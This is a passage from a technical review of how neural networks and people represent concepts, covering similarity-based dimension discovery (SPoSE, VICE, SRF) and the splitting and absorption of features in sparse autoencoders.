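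If shape is stronger than the interaction overall, abstraction rises above its final value and then declines, because the exponential phase gives shape a long lead and the interaction catches up only later. The smaller the initial weights, the closer α comes to 1 and the longer it stays there. A researcher who examined a network at that stage could find almost perfect attribute directions that further training would weaken.

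Small image networks, which are not linear, behaved much as the theory predicts. Yang and colleagues trained them on pictures of coloured shapes that also varied in size, orientation and background. Smaller initial weights led to higher peaks, and deeper networks ended with higher abstraction.

The theory supports attributes less strongly in non-linear networks. With ReLU, a common non-linear function that replaces negative values with zero, clean targets no longer guarantee perfect abstraction, and the structure of the inputs matters more. Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, ReLU and one smoother function can weaken a positive α but never strengthen it. They removed the non-linear function from one layer of the open language model Gemma 4 E2B and measured abstraction for 18 translation concepts, such as the step from "man" to "hombre". Abstraction rose for all 18,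 but classifiers trained on the activations generalised only about one percentage point better on average.

These results concern factors that the experimenters defined as binary. The measure of abstraction compares class averages, so it can't show whether the members of a class share one value or have many different values.

### Many tasks or one set of labels

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023), the tasks were binary, but the five factors behind them were continuous, comparable to the colour and shape of berries. An input network scrambled the factors into activations with nearly 200 dimensions, so that a classifier trained on one half of the range did badly on the other half. A second network then learned the tasks from these activations. Each task divided the five-dimensional factor space with a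 flat boundary at a random angle.

When the network was trained on a single task, its last hidden layer collapsed onto a line, since one number was enough to give the answer. With at least as many tasks as quantities, the layer represented all five quantities along straight directions, and a classifier trained on one half of the range now generalized to the other. Because the output layer is linear, the answer to each task has to change along some direction in the last hidden layer. Five different tasks therefore require five directions, and predicting the labels requires no other information.

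In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) calculated which code is best when a simple linear readout learns each of many tasks from examples, and the tasks depend on the same underlying quantities. The best code represents independent quantities along directions at right angles to one another. When examples are scarce, it also shrinks the directions for quantities that are less informative about the answers.

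Both results favour separate directions, but neither picks out a particular list of attributes. If the quantities all vary equally and the boundaries have random angles, a mixture of colour and shape is as good a factor as colour alone, so the tasks determine the space but not its axes. The tasks favour *red* and *square* over their mixtures only if they depend on red and square more often than on the mixtures.

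Image classifiers usually learn a single set of mutually exclusive labels. If training continues long after the network classifies its training images correctly, it can lead to neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. In neural collapse, the activations of each class gather around the class average, and the averages spread out until every pair is separated by the same angle (summarised in Sbailò and Ghiringhelli, 2025, *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding in Deep Neural Network*). Measured from their common centre, the averages of *K* classes then have a pairwise cosine of −1/(*K*−1), or −0.11 for ten classes.

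In a fully collapsed network, the average representation of a dog is as far from that of a cat as from that of a lorry. Additive clustering would need only its constant to reproduce these similarities, so the classes share no attributes. In practice, the class averages aren't always exactly equally spaced.

The linear theory leads to the same result. If each of the four classes has its own label, and the labels don't show that red squares and red circles are both red, the targets are equally far apart and $\nu_y$ is 1. After training, the noise ratio in the last of *L* hidden layers is $\nu_x^{1/(L+1)}\,\nu_y^{L/(L+1)}$, so deeper networks preserve less of the inputs' structure. For $\nu_x = 0.25$, final abstraction is 0.33 with one hidden layer and 0.07 with nine. Separate labels for shape and colour would produce perfect abstraction from the same pictures.

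### Layers that settle on two values

The training described so far produces directions, but it doesn't restrict the values along them to on or off. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli found on-or-off values in image classifiers with an extra linear layer just before the output. They penalized the squared length of this layer's activation vectors and strengthened the penalty as training went on. The penalty pulls all the vectors towards zero, while the classification task keeps different classes apart.

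Under this pressure, the activations of every neuron in the layer clustered around two values, one on each side of zero, and each class ended up at a corner of a hypercube. The clustering was checked by fitting two bell curves to each neuron's activations and dividing the distance between the peaks by the curves' average width.

| Images | With the penalty | Same layer without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
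| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 19.8 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 31.8 | 1.3 |

The two-valued code did not reduce accuracy, which was 95.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 with the penalty and 94.5 per cent without it. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli have no explanation for the hypercube, but they suggest that the easiest way to keep classes apart so close to zero is to put them on opposite sides of it in every dimension.

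But their penalty doesn't favour the neurons' axes, because a rotation leaves the vectors' lengths unchanged and the output weights can undo it. Some other part of the training must have aligned the hypercube with the neurons. This may have been the training algorithm, AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so depends on the choice of axes.

Each neuron in this layer divides the classes into two groups, so formally it is an attribute. But the class averages also moved towards the equal spacing of neural collapse. Corners of a hypercube can be equally far apart, like the codes for the four equidistant shapes, and every pair of classes then matches on the same number of neurons. The closer the averages come to equal spacing, the less the code reflects what a dog shares with a cat but not with a lorry.

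Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, found binary information in networks with no compressing layer. They trained 540 image classifiers and kept only the sign, positive or negative, of each neuron in the last hidden layer. To classify a new image, they found the training images that shared the most signs with it and took their most frequent label. In networks that were deep and wide enough, this method was about as accurate as the full network, even though the networks were far from neural collapse.

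They also tested whether the network depends on the signs or the magnitudes of its activations. Flipping 20 per cent of the signs in every layer reduced accuracy to chance. When they kept the signs and replaced every magnitude with a random number, residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, still classified 93 to 95 per cent of images correctly. Plain feedforward networks lost 32 to 36 percentage points of accuracy with three of the four non-linear functions, and about 2 with the fourth.

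Much of the contrast may come from how the experiment treated later layers. After changing the magnitudes, Göring and colleagues restored the correct signs in every later layer, to keep the magnitudes from affecting the signs, whereas the damage from flipped signs could build up. Within one layer, the two kinds of damage are similar in size. Flipping a fifth of the signs leaves a vector with a cosine of about 0.6 with the original, and random magnitudes with the right signs leave a cosine of about 0.64 if the activations follow a bell curve.

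Signs can also preserve the angles between vectors in a continuous space. A random flat boundary through the origin separates two vectors with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. With 1,000 such boundaries, the share of differing signs gives the angle to within about 3 degrees. Choosing the image with the most matching signs would then be nearly the same as choosing the one at the smallest angle. Although the signs are binary, nobody has shown that they correspond to attributes that several classes share, such as *animal*.

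### When the factor itself is continuous

The mechanisms that separate *royal* from *female* work just as well on quantities that vary by degree. Suppose age, *a*, ranges from −1 to 1 and contributes $\gamma a_i a_j$ to the logarithm of co-occurrence. Its coordinate is then $\sqrt{\gamma}\,a$, so "baby", "child", "teenager" and "adult" lie in order along a line. "Kitten" minus "cat" plus "dog" can still give "puppy", although age has no natural division into young and old. If co-occurrence depends instead on how close two ages are, the words generally need more than one dimension and lie on a curve.

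Discrete and continuous patterns also grow in the same way in linear networks, because a pattern's growth depends on its strength in the inputs and targets, not on how many values it takes. In Johnston and Fusi's experiment, the labels were binary, but the hidden layer still represented the quantities behind them as continuous. A network trained only to label berries as edible or inedible can therefore still represent degrees of ripeness.

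## What dimensions appear when networks are studied through similarity?

A berry can be ripe to any degree, but it can't have less than no ripeness. Many properties behave this way, which suggests a compromise between attributes and a continuous space. Each item gets a value on several graded dimensions. No value is below zero, many are at or near zero, and the similarity of two items is the dot product of their values:

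$$s_{ij} = \sum_k x_{ik}x_{jk}, \qquad x_{ik}\ge 0$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is the value of item *i* on dimension *k*. The common-features model behind additive clustering is the special case in which each dimension can only be zero or the square root of its weight. In the robin example, *flies* was 1 for the robin and 0 for the dog. A chicken, which flies badly, could now have a value of 0.3 on *flies*. Its similarity would then be 3 + 0.3 = 3.3 to the robin and 0.3 to the aeroplane.

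Non-negative contributions can't cancel each other, and they also limit how far the axes can turn. This limit is strict only if the table contains enough zeros. Items at (1, 0) and (0, 1) fix the axes, because any small turn makes a coordinate negative. With items at (2, 1) and (1, 2), the axes can turn about 26 degrees in either direction, and each turn gives different dimensions.

### From choices to dimensions

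Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE) finds such dimensions from people's choices. Charles Zheng and colleagues introduced it in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, and Hebart and colleagues followed with a longer article in 2020.

Zheng and colleagues used 1.45 million choices by online workers, who saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out, which amounts to picking the most similar pair. The photographs had no labels and covered 1,854 kinds of object, so the choices covered little more than a thousandth of the possible triplets. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. A tomato probably goes with milk if the third object is a table. If the other objects are a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick, because both are red, or with the rock, because people can throw both.

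SPoSE treats each choice as partly random. The probability of choosing the pair *i*, *j* from the triplet *i*, *j*, *k* is

$$p(i,j) = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(s_{ij})+\exp(s_{ik})+\exp(s_{jk})}$$

*VICE* (2022), which presents a later version of the method, uses a suit, a flamingo and a car as its example. Suppose the values for *man-made*, *animal* and *colourful* are (1, 0, 0) for the suit, (0, 1.5, 1) for the flamingo and (1.2, 0, 0.5) for the car.

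| Pair | Similarity | Exponential | Probability (%) | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| suit, car | 1.2 | 3.32 | 55.6 | flamingo |
| flamingo, car | 0.5 | 1.65 | 27.6 | suit |
| suit, flamingo | 0 | 1.00 | 16.8 | car |

The flamingo's high value for *animal* has no effect here, because neither of the other objects is an animal.

The program starts with random values on 90 dimensions and adjusts them to minimise

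$$-\sum_t \log p_t + \lambda\sum_{i,k}x_{ik}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the choice that somebody actually made in triplet *t*. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every value above zero. The researchers set its strength, λ, to the level that best predicted choices they had kept out of the fitting.

The penalty also reduces the number of dimensions. If two dimensions are identical, with value *v* for a given object, a single dimension with value 1.41*v* produces the same dot products. The pair adds 2*v* per object to the penalty and the single dimension adds only 1.41*v*, so the program merges them. Dimensions that explain too little shrink towards zero. After removing these, Zheng and colleagues had 49 dimensions left, and a typical object used 14 of them.

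Some of the zeros come from the penalty rather than the data. The items at (2, 1) and (1, 2) have values that add up to 6. Rotating both by 26 degrees gives (2.24, 0) and (1.79, 1.34), which add up to 5.37. This lowers the penalty without changing the similarities. Rotating them the other way gives the same total but puts the zero in the other item.

With other random starting points, the program found between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, about 39 of them matched a dimension in any other run with a correlation of at least 0.8. The dimensions predicted 63.7 per cent of new choices. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent, and no model could have exceeded about 67.3 per cent because people disagree with one another.

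### Naming the dimensions

The fitted dimensions have no names, so a researcher names each one by looking at the objects with the highest values and working out what they have in common. Zheng and colleagues also tried to predict each dimension, using only non-negative weights, from 5,929 yes-or-no features that people had listed for objects in an earlier study. The median correlation between a dimension and its prediction was 0.58. The prediction for one dimension depended mostly on features of animals, and the prediction for another mostly on *is red*.

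A later version of SPoSE, fitted to 4.7 million choices, has 66 dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for them such as "animal-related" and "red", but also "wood-related or brown" and "tools or elongated". Wooden things are often brown and tools are often long, so each pair of properties can share a single dimension.

Zheng and colleagues wrote that their method "blends the featural and dimensional approaches". If two of three objects belong to the same category, they share several dimensions that the third lacks, so the choice of the odd one out depends mostly on the number of shared dimensions, as it would with discrete attributes. If all three are animals, they share most of their dimensions, so the choice depends on their values along those dimensions.

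The dimensions also partly match ratings of how typical an object is of its category. The dot product of an object's values on the dimensions with its category's average values had a median correlation of 0.55 with these ratings across nine categories. The correlation was 0.69 for weapons but −0.14 for animals. Even the high correlations don't require graded values, since a typical weapon may share more discrete attributes with other weapons than an atypical one does.

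### What an image classifier finds similar

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues gave a neural network the same task. They ran 24,102 photographs of the 1,854 objects through VGG-16, an image classifier, and kept the activations of the last hidden layer. For each triplet, they computed the dot product of each pair's activations and counted the pair with the largest one as the network's choice. They did this for 20 million triplets and compared the results with 4.7 million human choices.

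They used the VICE method, which estimates how uncertain each value is. It starts by assuming that a value belongs either to a narrow peak at zero or to a broad range, instead of using a penalty. It removes a dimension if too few objects are reliably above zero on it. This left 70 dimensions for the network, which explained 84 per cent of the variance in similarity, and 68 for people, which explained 83 per cent.

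Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, classified each one as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear. They agreed in 82 per cent of cases, and a third rater settled the rest. Most human dimensions were semantic, such as *food-related*, whereas the network had many more visual or mixed dimensions, such as *round* or *green and organic*. Four other networks showed the same bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions.

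Such classifications depend on who makes them. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) asked three recent language models to describe 1,059 dimensions from the same images that human raters had seen. The broad types based on these descriptions matched the human raters' majority choice for only 52 per cent of the dimensions.

The similarities from VGG-16 and from people correlated at 0.55. The best-matching pairs of dimensions reached 0.80, but many others matched poorly. Even a good match could be misleading, since some animals had very low values on the network dimension that matched the human *animal* dimension, while cages and mesh had high ones. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues had already checked the names of the network's dimensions by generating images with extreme values and by changing the colour, shape and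 background of photographs, and the results mostly supported the names. The discrepancies became clear only when the researchers looked for images with a high value on one dimension of a matched pair and a low value on the other.

They also tested which dimensions affect the choices by deleting one at a time and recalculating the probabilities. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, while visual and mixed ones mattered most for the network. People and the network sometimes picked the same odd one out based on different dimensions, so matching choices do not show that they share dimensions.

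The network's dimensions are closely related to directions in its activation space. Weighted sums of the 4,096 activations predicted every dimension with an $R^2$ above 0.75, and most with an $R^2$ above 0.85. But this doesn't show that VGG-16 uses these directions to classify images.

Training with language seems to make a network's similarities between objects more like people's. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, tried to match each object in a network with the same object in people's similarities, using only the distances within each system. With CLIP models, which learn from images with captions, they matched up to 20 per cent of the objects correctly. With networks trained on images without labels or captions, they matched single objects no better than chance, although objects still formed broad, human-like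 categories.

### Asking language models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements by asking language models about the same 1,854 objects. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which handles only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handles images. SPoSE produced 66 dimensions for each model.

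Du and colleagues could interpret these dimensions, and the objects formed groups much like those in human judgements. The dimensions also corresponded closely to activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. The models' dimensions were not identical to people's. Xinhua (2025) reports that the multimodal models' choices matched people's better than the other models' did.

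These results concern the models' answers. Text about animals, food and tools contains a lot of information about what people find similar, and a model could use it to answer well without storing 66 separate quantities. For VGG-16, by contrast, the choices came directly from the activations.

### Similarity-Based Representation Factorization

Both studies reduced similarity to choices between three objects. In May 2026, Mahner, Lam and colleagues published Similarity-Based Representation Factorization (SRF), which works with any symmetric similarity matrix *S* that has no negative entries. It looks for a table *W*, with a row for each item and a column for each dimension, such that

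$$S \approx WW^T, \qquad W \ge 0$$

This is the same dot-product formula as in SPoSE, but the program minimises the squared errors in the similarities instead of predicting single choices.

The error counts only measured entries, so the matrix can have gaps. The program keeps a second, complete matrix *Z* and repeats three steps. It adjusts *W* one value at a time to bring $WW^T$ closer to *Z*. It then sets each measured entry of *Z* to a compromise between the data and $WW^T$, and fills the gaps from $WW^T$ alone. Finally, it records the remaining difference between *Z* and $WW^T$ as a correction for the next round. In simulations, this worked better than filling the gaps before the fit with typical values or with values from similar items.

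Activations often include negative numbers, so their dot products can be negative as well. In that case, SRF converts the distance *d* between two activation vectors into a similarity:

$$s = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Mahner, Lam and colleagues set σ to 0.4 times the median distance because this had given stable and accurate results in earlier work. Two items at the median distance then have a similarity of only 0.04, so at least half of all pairs count as almost completely dissimilar. This choice favours dimensions that cover small groups of similar items, regardless of how the network uses larger distances.

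### Choosing the number of dimensions

SRF chooses the number of dimensions by hiding some similarities and checking how well the others predict them. The usual version of this test can fail because the entries of a similarity matrix depend on one another. With a single dimension, for example, $s_{ij} = w_iw_j$, so $s_{23} = s_{12}s_{13}/s_{11}$. If $s_{12} = 2$, $s_{13} = 6$ and $s_{11} = 4$, then $s_{23}$ must be 3, so hiding it tests nothing.

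The same happens with *r* dimensions and *n* items once the program has roughly *nr* suitable entries. Without noise, a model with too many dimensions can then predict the hidden entries as well as the correct model, so the test gives no reason to stop adding dimensions.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues therefore discard part of the matrix before testing. They find the smallest share of entries that preserves at least 90 per cent of the strength of the matrix's main patterns, and keep enough entries to train on about that share and test on the remainder. They split the retained entries into five parts, test on each part in turn, repeat this with five different splits, and choose the number of dimensions with the lowest average error.

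They intend this to leave too few entries to determine the hidden ones, but it may not always do so. For CLIP, the rule used 71 per cent of the pairs, or about 1.2 million, for training. With 1,854 items and 40 dimensions, about 73,000 well-chosen pairs would be enough to determine the rest if there were no noise. Simulations provide better evidence for the rule, because in them it found the true number of dimensions more accurately than two standard methods.

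### From clusters to diffuse memberships

The simulations also varied how each item's total value of 1 was spread over the dimensions. This ranged from nearly all of it on a single dimension, which made the items form clusters, to a spread over many dimensions. SRF recovered the true dimensions accurately when the items were clustered or moderately mixed, and less accurately as their values became more spread out. Moderate noise had little effect on accuracy.

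When memberships are diffuse, few of them are zero, and without zeros the axes can rotate, as with the items at (2, 1) and (1, 2). Such a method is therefore most reliable when the data already resemble a list of attributes that each apply to few items.

The real data came from people, brains and one neural network. In the table, reliability measures how closely the dimensions from different random starts agree, with a maximum of 1.

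| Data | Items | Dimensions | $R^2$ | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements of faces, bodies and objects | 92 | 2 | 0.67 | >0.99 |
| Human ratings of animals | 120 | 10 | 0.90 | >0.99 |
| Human ratings of mixed images | 120 | 6 | 0.86 | >0.99 |
| Human odd-one-out choices | 1,854 | 35 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| CLIP activations | 1,854 | 40 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Macaque visual cortex | 1,854 | 78 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
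| Human brain scans | 9,841 | 78 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Human word associations | 8,647 | 268 | – | 0.94 |

CLIP's dimensions included colours and the difference between living and non-living things. For the word associations, only 1.27 per cent of pairs had a positive similarity, so the test measured whether the model could tell these pairs from the others. Given one pair of each kind, it ranked the positive pair higher 95 per cent of the time.

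The number of dimensions means little by itself, because it depends on the method used. From the same 4.7 million odd-one-out choices, SPoSE produced 66 dimensions, VICE 68 and SRF only 35. Yet SRF predicted 64.0 per cent of new choices and SPoSE 64.1 per cent, so a researcher could report either 35 or 66 human dimensions with almost no difference in predictive accuracy.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues argue that getting the number of dimensions somewhat wrong does little harm. But their theorem gives only a lower bound on the resulting error, so it doesn't rule out a large error.

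### The same model on three tasks

Dimensions found with one task may not apply to another. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, gave people three tasks about 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools. In the first, people listed features of the items, and raters checked every feature against every item. In the second, people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. In the last, they rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 7. The researchers then gave the same tasks to GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

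They turned each set of answers into a three-dimensional map and measured how much of the variance in one map's distances another map explained.

| Maps compared | People (%) | GPT-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Features and word choices | 96 | 72 |
| Features and ratings | 84 | under 50 |
| Word choices and ratings | 72 | under 50 |

The human maps agreed well even though the features came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium and the other answers from American workers. Suresh and colleagues concluded that people have a stable core of concepts, but that a language model may organise its concepts differently for each task because it computes each word's representation from the surrounding text.

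These results may only show that GPT-3 was bad at using a seven-point scale. Both low values involve its ratings, which also matched the human maps worst. Its features and word choices agreed with each other as well as the two least similar human maps did. The high agreement among the human maps is probably due largely to the obvious difference between reptiles and tools.

Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set of concepts or more elaborate prompts could give different results. When they asked some models to reason step by step, agreement between tasks improved in only some of those models and stayed well below the human level.

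*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had language models infer concepts from the text in their prompts and found that the models' representations converged on a shared structure that did not depend on context. This weakens the claim that language models can't have a stable core. But the study used a different task, so it doesn't explain why GPT-3's ratings disagreed with its other answers.

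### Are the values really graded?

Two-valued attributes can produce values between zero and the maximum, so such values don't rule them out. Suppose people represent *has feathers* and *has a beak* as two attributes, each with the value 0 or 1. Nearly everything with feathers has a beak, so the sparsity penalty may merge the two into one dimension. A robin, which has both, then gets 1.41. A turtle, which has a beak but no feathers, gets 0.71, and a dog gets 0. The turtle seems to have a single property to a moderate degree, although it has one attribute fully and lacks the other.

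Pooling choices from many people can have the same effect. If half of them notice that an object is valuable and half don't, the fit may give it an intermediate score on the *valuable* dimension. Conversely, the sparsity penalty, like the one in MAPCLUS, can make a continuous quantity look more like a discrete attribute.

A direct test would fit both binary and graded values to the same data. Zheng and colleagues fitted only graded values, as did Mahner and his co-authors with VICE and SRF. The closest comparison is still by Peterson and Griffiths, who compared a network's binary layer with earlier results from graded activations. But those earlier results came from different networks, so the binary layer's slightly worse fit may not be due to its binary values.

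For the odd-one-out data, the test could start from the existing dimensions. A program would limit each dimension to two values, zero and one positive number, then refit which objects get the positive number and how large it is, and predict new choices. The program would also need to be able to add dimensions, because one graded dimension may stand for several attributes. If the two-valued model needed many more dimensions to match the graded model's predictive accuracy, that would favour graded values as the simpler description.

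## Do sparse autoencoders find the attributes inside a network?

The methods in the previous section used at most a few hundred dimensions to describe a chosen set of items. A language model must handle anything people write about, so it presumably represents far more properties, perhaps more than it has neurons. Sparse autoencoders are designed for models that represent this many properties.

### More features than dimensions

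Some neurons in image classifiers respond to a single property, such as a curve at a certain angle. Many others respond to several unrelated properties, and in language models single-purpose neurons seem to be rare, so researchers can't simply read a network's attributes off its neurons. Elhage and colleagues explained these mixed responses by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't exactly at right angles to each other. In *n* dimensions, only *n* directions can be at exact right angles to each other, but when *n* is large, far more can be at nearly right angles.

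Superposition makes features interfere with each other. In the pentagon from the first section, the cosine between the directions of two features is 0.31 if they are neighbours and −0.81 if they aren't. If one feature is active with strength 1, the dot products of the activation vector with the five directions are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, so only the active feature exceeds a threshold of 0.4. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both active with strength 1, the dot product for each is only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the dot product for the inactive feature between them is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so only the inactive feature exceeds the threshold. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

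### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo superposition. Its encoder converts an activation vector *x* into a long list *f* of activation strengths, most of which are zero, and its decoder rebuilds *x* from the list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of *f* is the strength of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The directions together form the dictionary. The function σ sets low values to zero, and the two *b* terms are constants. Researchers train the SAE on activations from a large body of text to minimise

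$$|x-\hat x|^2 + \lambda\sum_k f_k$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty like the one in SPoSE. Every direction has length 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

Suppose the activation vector is (2, 1) and the dictionary has four latents with made-up names. The encoder takes the dot product of the vector with each latent's direction and keeps the values above 0.5.

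| Latent | Direction | Dot product | Activation strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| *animal* | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| *flies* | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| *red* | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0 |
| *machine* | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1 | 0 |

The decoder computes 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (2, 1), so the reconstruction is perfect. Without the threshold, *red* would add 0.4·(0.6, −0.8) and the result would be (2.24, 0.68). The penalty matters too, because *flies* at 3.67 and *red* at 3.33 would also give (2, 1), but their strengths add up to 7, compared with 3 for *animal* and *flies*.

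Early SAEs used ReLU for σ. To set *red* to zero, these encoders have to subtract a constant from the dot products. Subtracting 0.5 from all of them also shrinks *animal* and *flies* to 1.5 and 0.5. JumpReLU, a later design, leaves values above the threshold unchanged, as in the table. TopK, another later design, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents.

Like the directions in the theory of Peng and colleagues, latents resemble a long list of attributes of which only a few apply to each input, but with graded strengths. Each latent is a graded dimension with a definite "off" state. (Some researchers have built autoencoders with on-or-off activations, and others have fitted dictionaries to quantities that vary along a curve.)

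Researchers decomposed word vectors this way long before large language models existed. In 2012, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell turned word counts into sparse, non-negative vectors whose dimensions people found easier to interpret. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues expanded existing word vectors into longer, sparse ones, and tried a version with only zeros and ones. Arora and colleagues later rebuilt each word vector from at most five of about 2,000 directions, which separated the meanings of words such as "tie". In 2023, two groups applied SAEs to the activations of language models.

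### Latents that split and combine

One of the two groups, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, noticed that the latents depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three latents instead, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. This feature splitting can be harmless, since a researcher can group the three latents again.

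The sparsity penalty also favours latents that combine unrelated attributes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with pictures of three shapes in three colours. A small dictionary can represent them with six latents, two of which are active for each picture. If those two are at right angles and each has strength 1, their strengths sum to 2, and the penalty grows with this sum. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination. A single *blue square* latent, pointing halfway between *blue* and *square*, can then replace the two with a strength of only 1.41.

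Dictionary size matters for any theory of shared attributes. A blue square and a blue circle share the latent *blue* in the small dictionary but share no latents in the large one, although the directions of their latents still have a cosine of 0.5. An analyst who counted shared latents in the large dictionary would conclude that the two pictures have nothing in common.

Leask and colleagues looked for both effects in eight SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from the 1,536-latent SAE into the 768-latent one, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error. Latents whose cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Latents with a closer match tended to increase the error, because the SAE then represented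 the same thing twice. Some of these closer matches resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as *blue square* resembles *blue* and *square*.

They then trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first, using each latent's direction as an input. It decomposed a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, and the parts were similar to latents in smaller dictionaries. The second SAE also has a sparsity penalty, so its parts aren't necessarily indivisible either.

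Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and large ones contain latents that divide into parts. Peng and colleagues conceded that SAEs also learn different latents from different random starting points. Leask and colleagues concluded that larger SAEs are unlikely to produce a canonical list, meaning a unique and complete list of indivisible latents. They are unsure whether such a list exists, and recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

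### The word "short"

A latent can also fail to activate on some inputs that its name covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that represent the first letter of a word. First letters are a good test case because a word either starts with S or doesn't, and many otherwise unrelated words share the attribute.

Researchers tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Google DeepMind had released for its language model Gemma 2 2B. One SAE had a latent that was active for most words starting with S but not for "short", where a latent that responded to variants of "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that best separated S-words from other words, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it was about five times as strongly active, so it contributed about as much along that direction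 as the main latent did for other S-words.

To see which latent the model used, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero and measured how much this lowered the model's score for S relative to other letters. For "short", the specific latent had by far the largest effect. The effect almost disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction. They call this absorption because the specific latent has taken in the general attribute.

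The researchers identified the cause with a toy experiment. They built activations from four features at right angles, the first active 25 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent, and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. Then they made the second feature active only when the first was, as "short" always comes with "starts with S". The first latent became inactive whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent pointed in the direction of the two features' sum. One latent with strength 1.41 replaced two with strength 1, as with the blue square.

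Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity wasn't enough to prevent it. The first-letter attribute was present as a direction in the network, but the SAEs represented it badly. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations labeled with the correct answers, identified first letters better than any SAE latent did.

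### What an optimal dictionary looks like

Splitting and absorption could mean that networks have no fixed attributes, or only that SAEs distort them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) supports the second explanation. Dorrell asked which dictionaries can minimise the reconstruction error plus the penalty, however the data were produced. He assumed an ideal encoder that always finds the best strengths.

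An optimal dictionary has to satisfy a condition on the angles between its directions. For two latents that are each inactive for some inputs, it amounts to

$$\frac{\min f_2}{\bar f_2} \;\le\; 1-\cos\theta \;\le\; \frac{\max f_2}{\bar f_2}$$

Here θ is the angle between the two directions and $\bar f_2$ is the second latent's average strength over all inputs. The minimum and maximum cover only inputs where the first latent is inactive.

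If the first latent is *dog* and the second is *labrador*, the second is inactive whenever the first is, so the maximum is 0 and cos θ has to be 1. The two latents then have the same direction and can't represent different things, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both a category and one of its subcategories. It can contain *labrador* and *dog other than a labrador*, because either can be active without the other. Nested categories always allow such alternatives, as with *animal other than a bird* in an earlier section. The sparsity penalty selects these alternatives even if the network represents *dog* along a single direction.

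Splitting also has no natural stopping point. If two latents are active for an input, a single latent pointing in that input's direction can replace them with less total activation. With enough latents, a dictionary with one latent per input is optimal, except that inputs in the same direction can share one. The semi-binary factorisation also allows this useless solution, in which each item gets a private attribute.

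An SAE can also make one continuous quantity look like two attributes. Dorrell proves that an SAE trained on a single quantity needs either one latent or two with opposite directions. When the penalty is small, it needs two if the quantity is above its minimum for more than half of the inputs. A temperature that varies around an average would thus produce one latent for warm and one for cold.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations did appear when he applied the same SAE to computer code or to French and German text, so not all data satisfy the condition. These violations tended to involve one latent that was active only when another was. However, his conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they ignore the limits of real encoders.

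If the objective causes the distortion, a different objective might reduce it. Bussmann and colleagues train nested dictionaries together and require each one, even the smallest, to reconstruct the activations by itself, which helps keep general latents from being divided among specific ones. Costa and colleagues select latents one at a time, choosing each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained, so a general latent can be selected before a specific one.

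### Representational atoms

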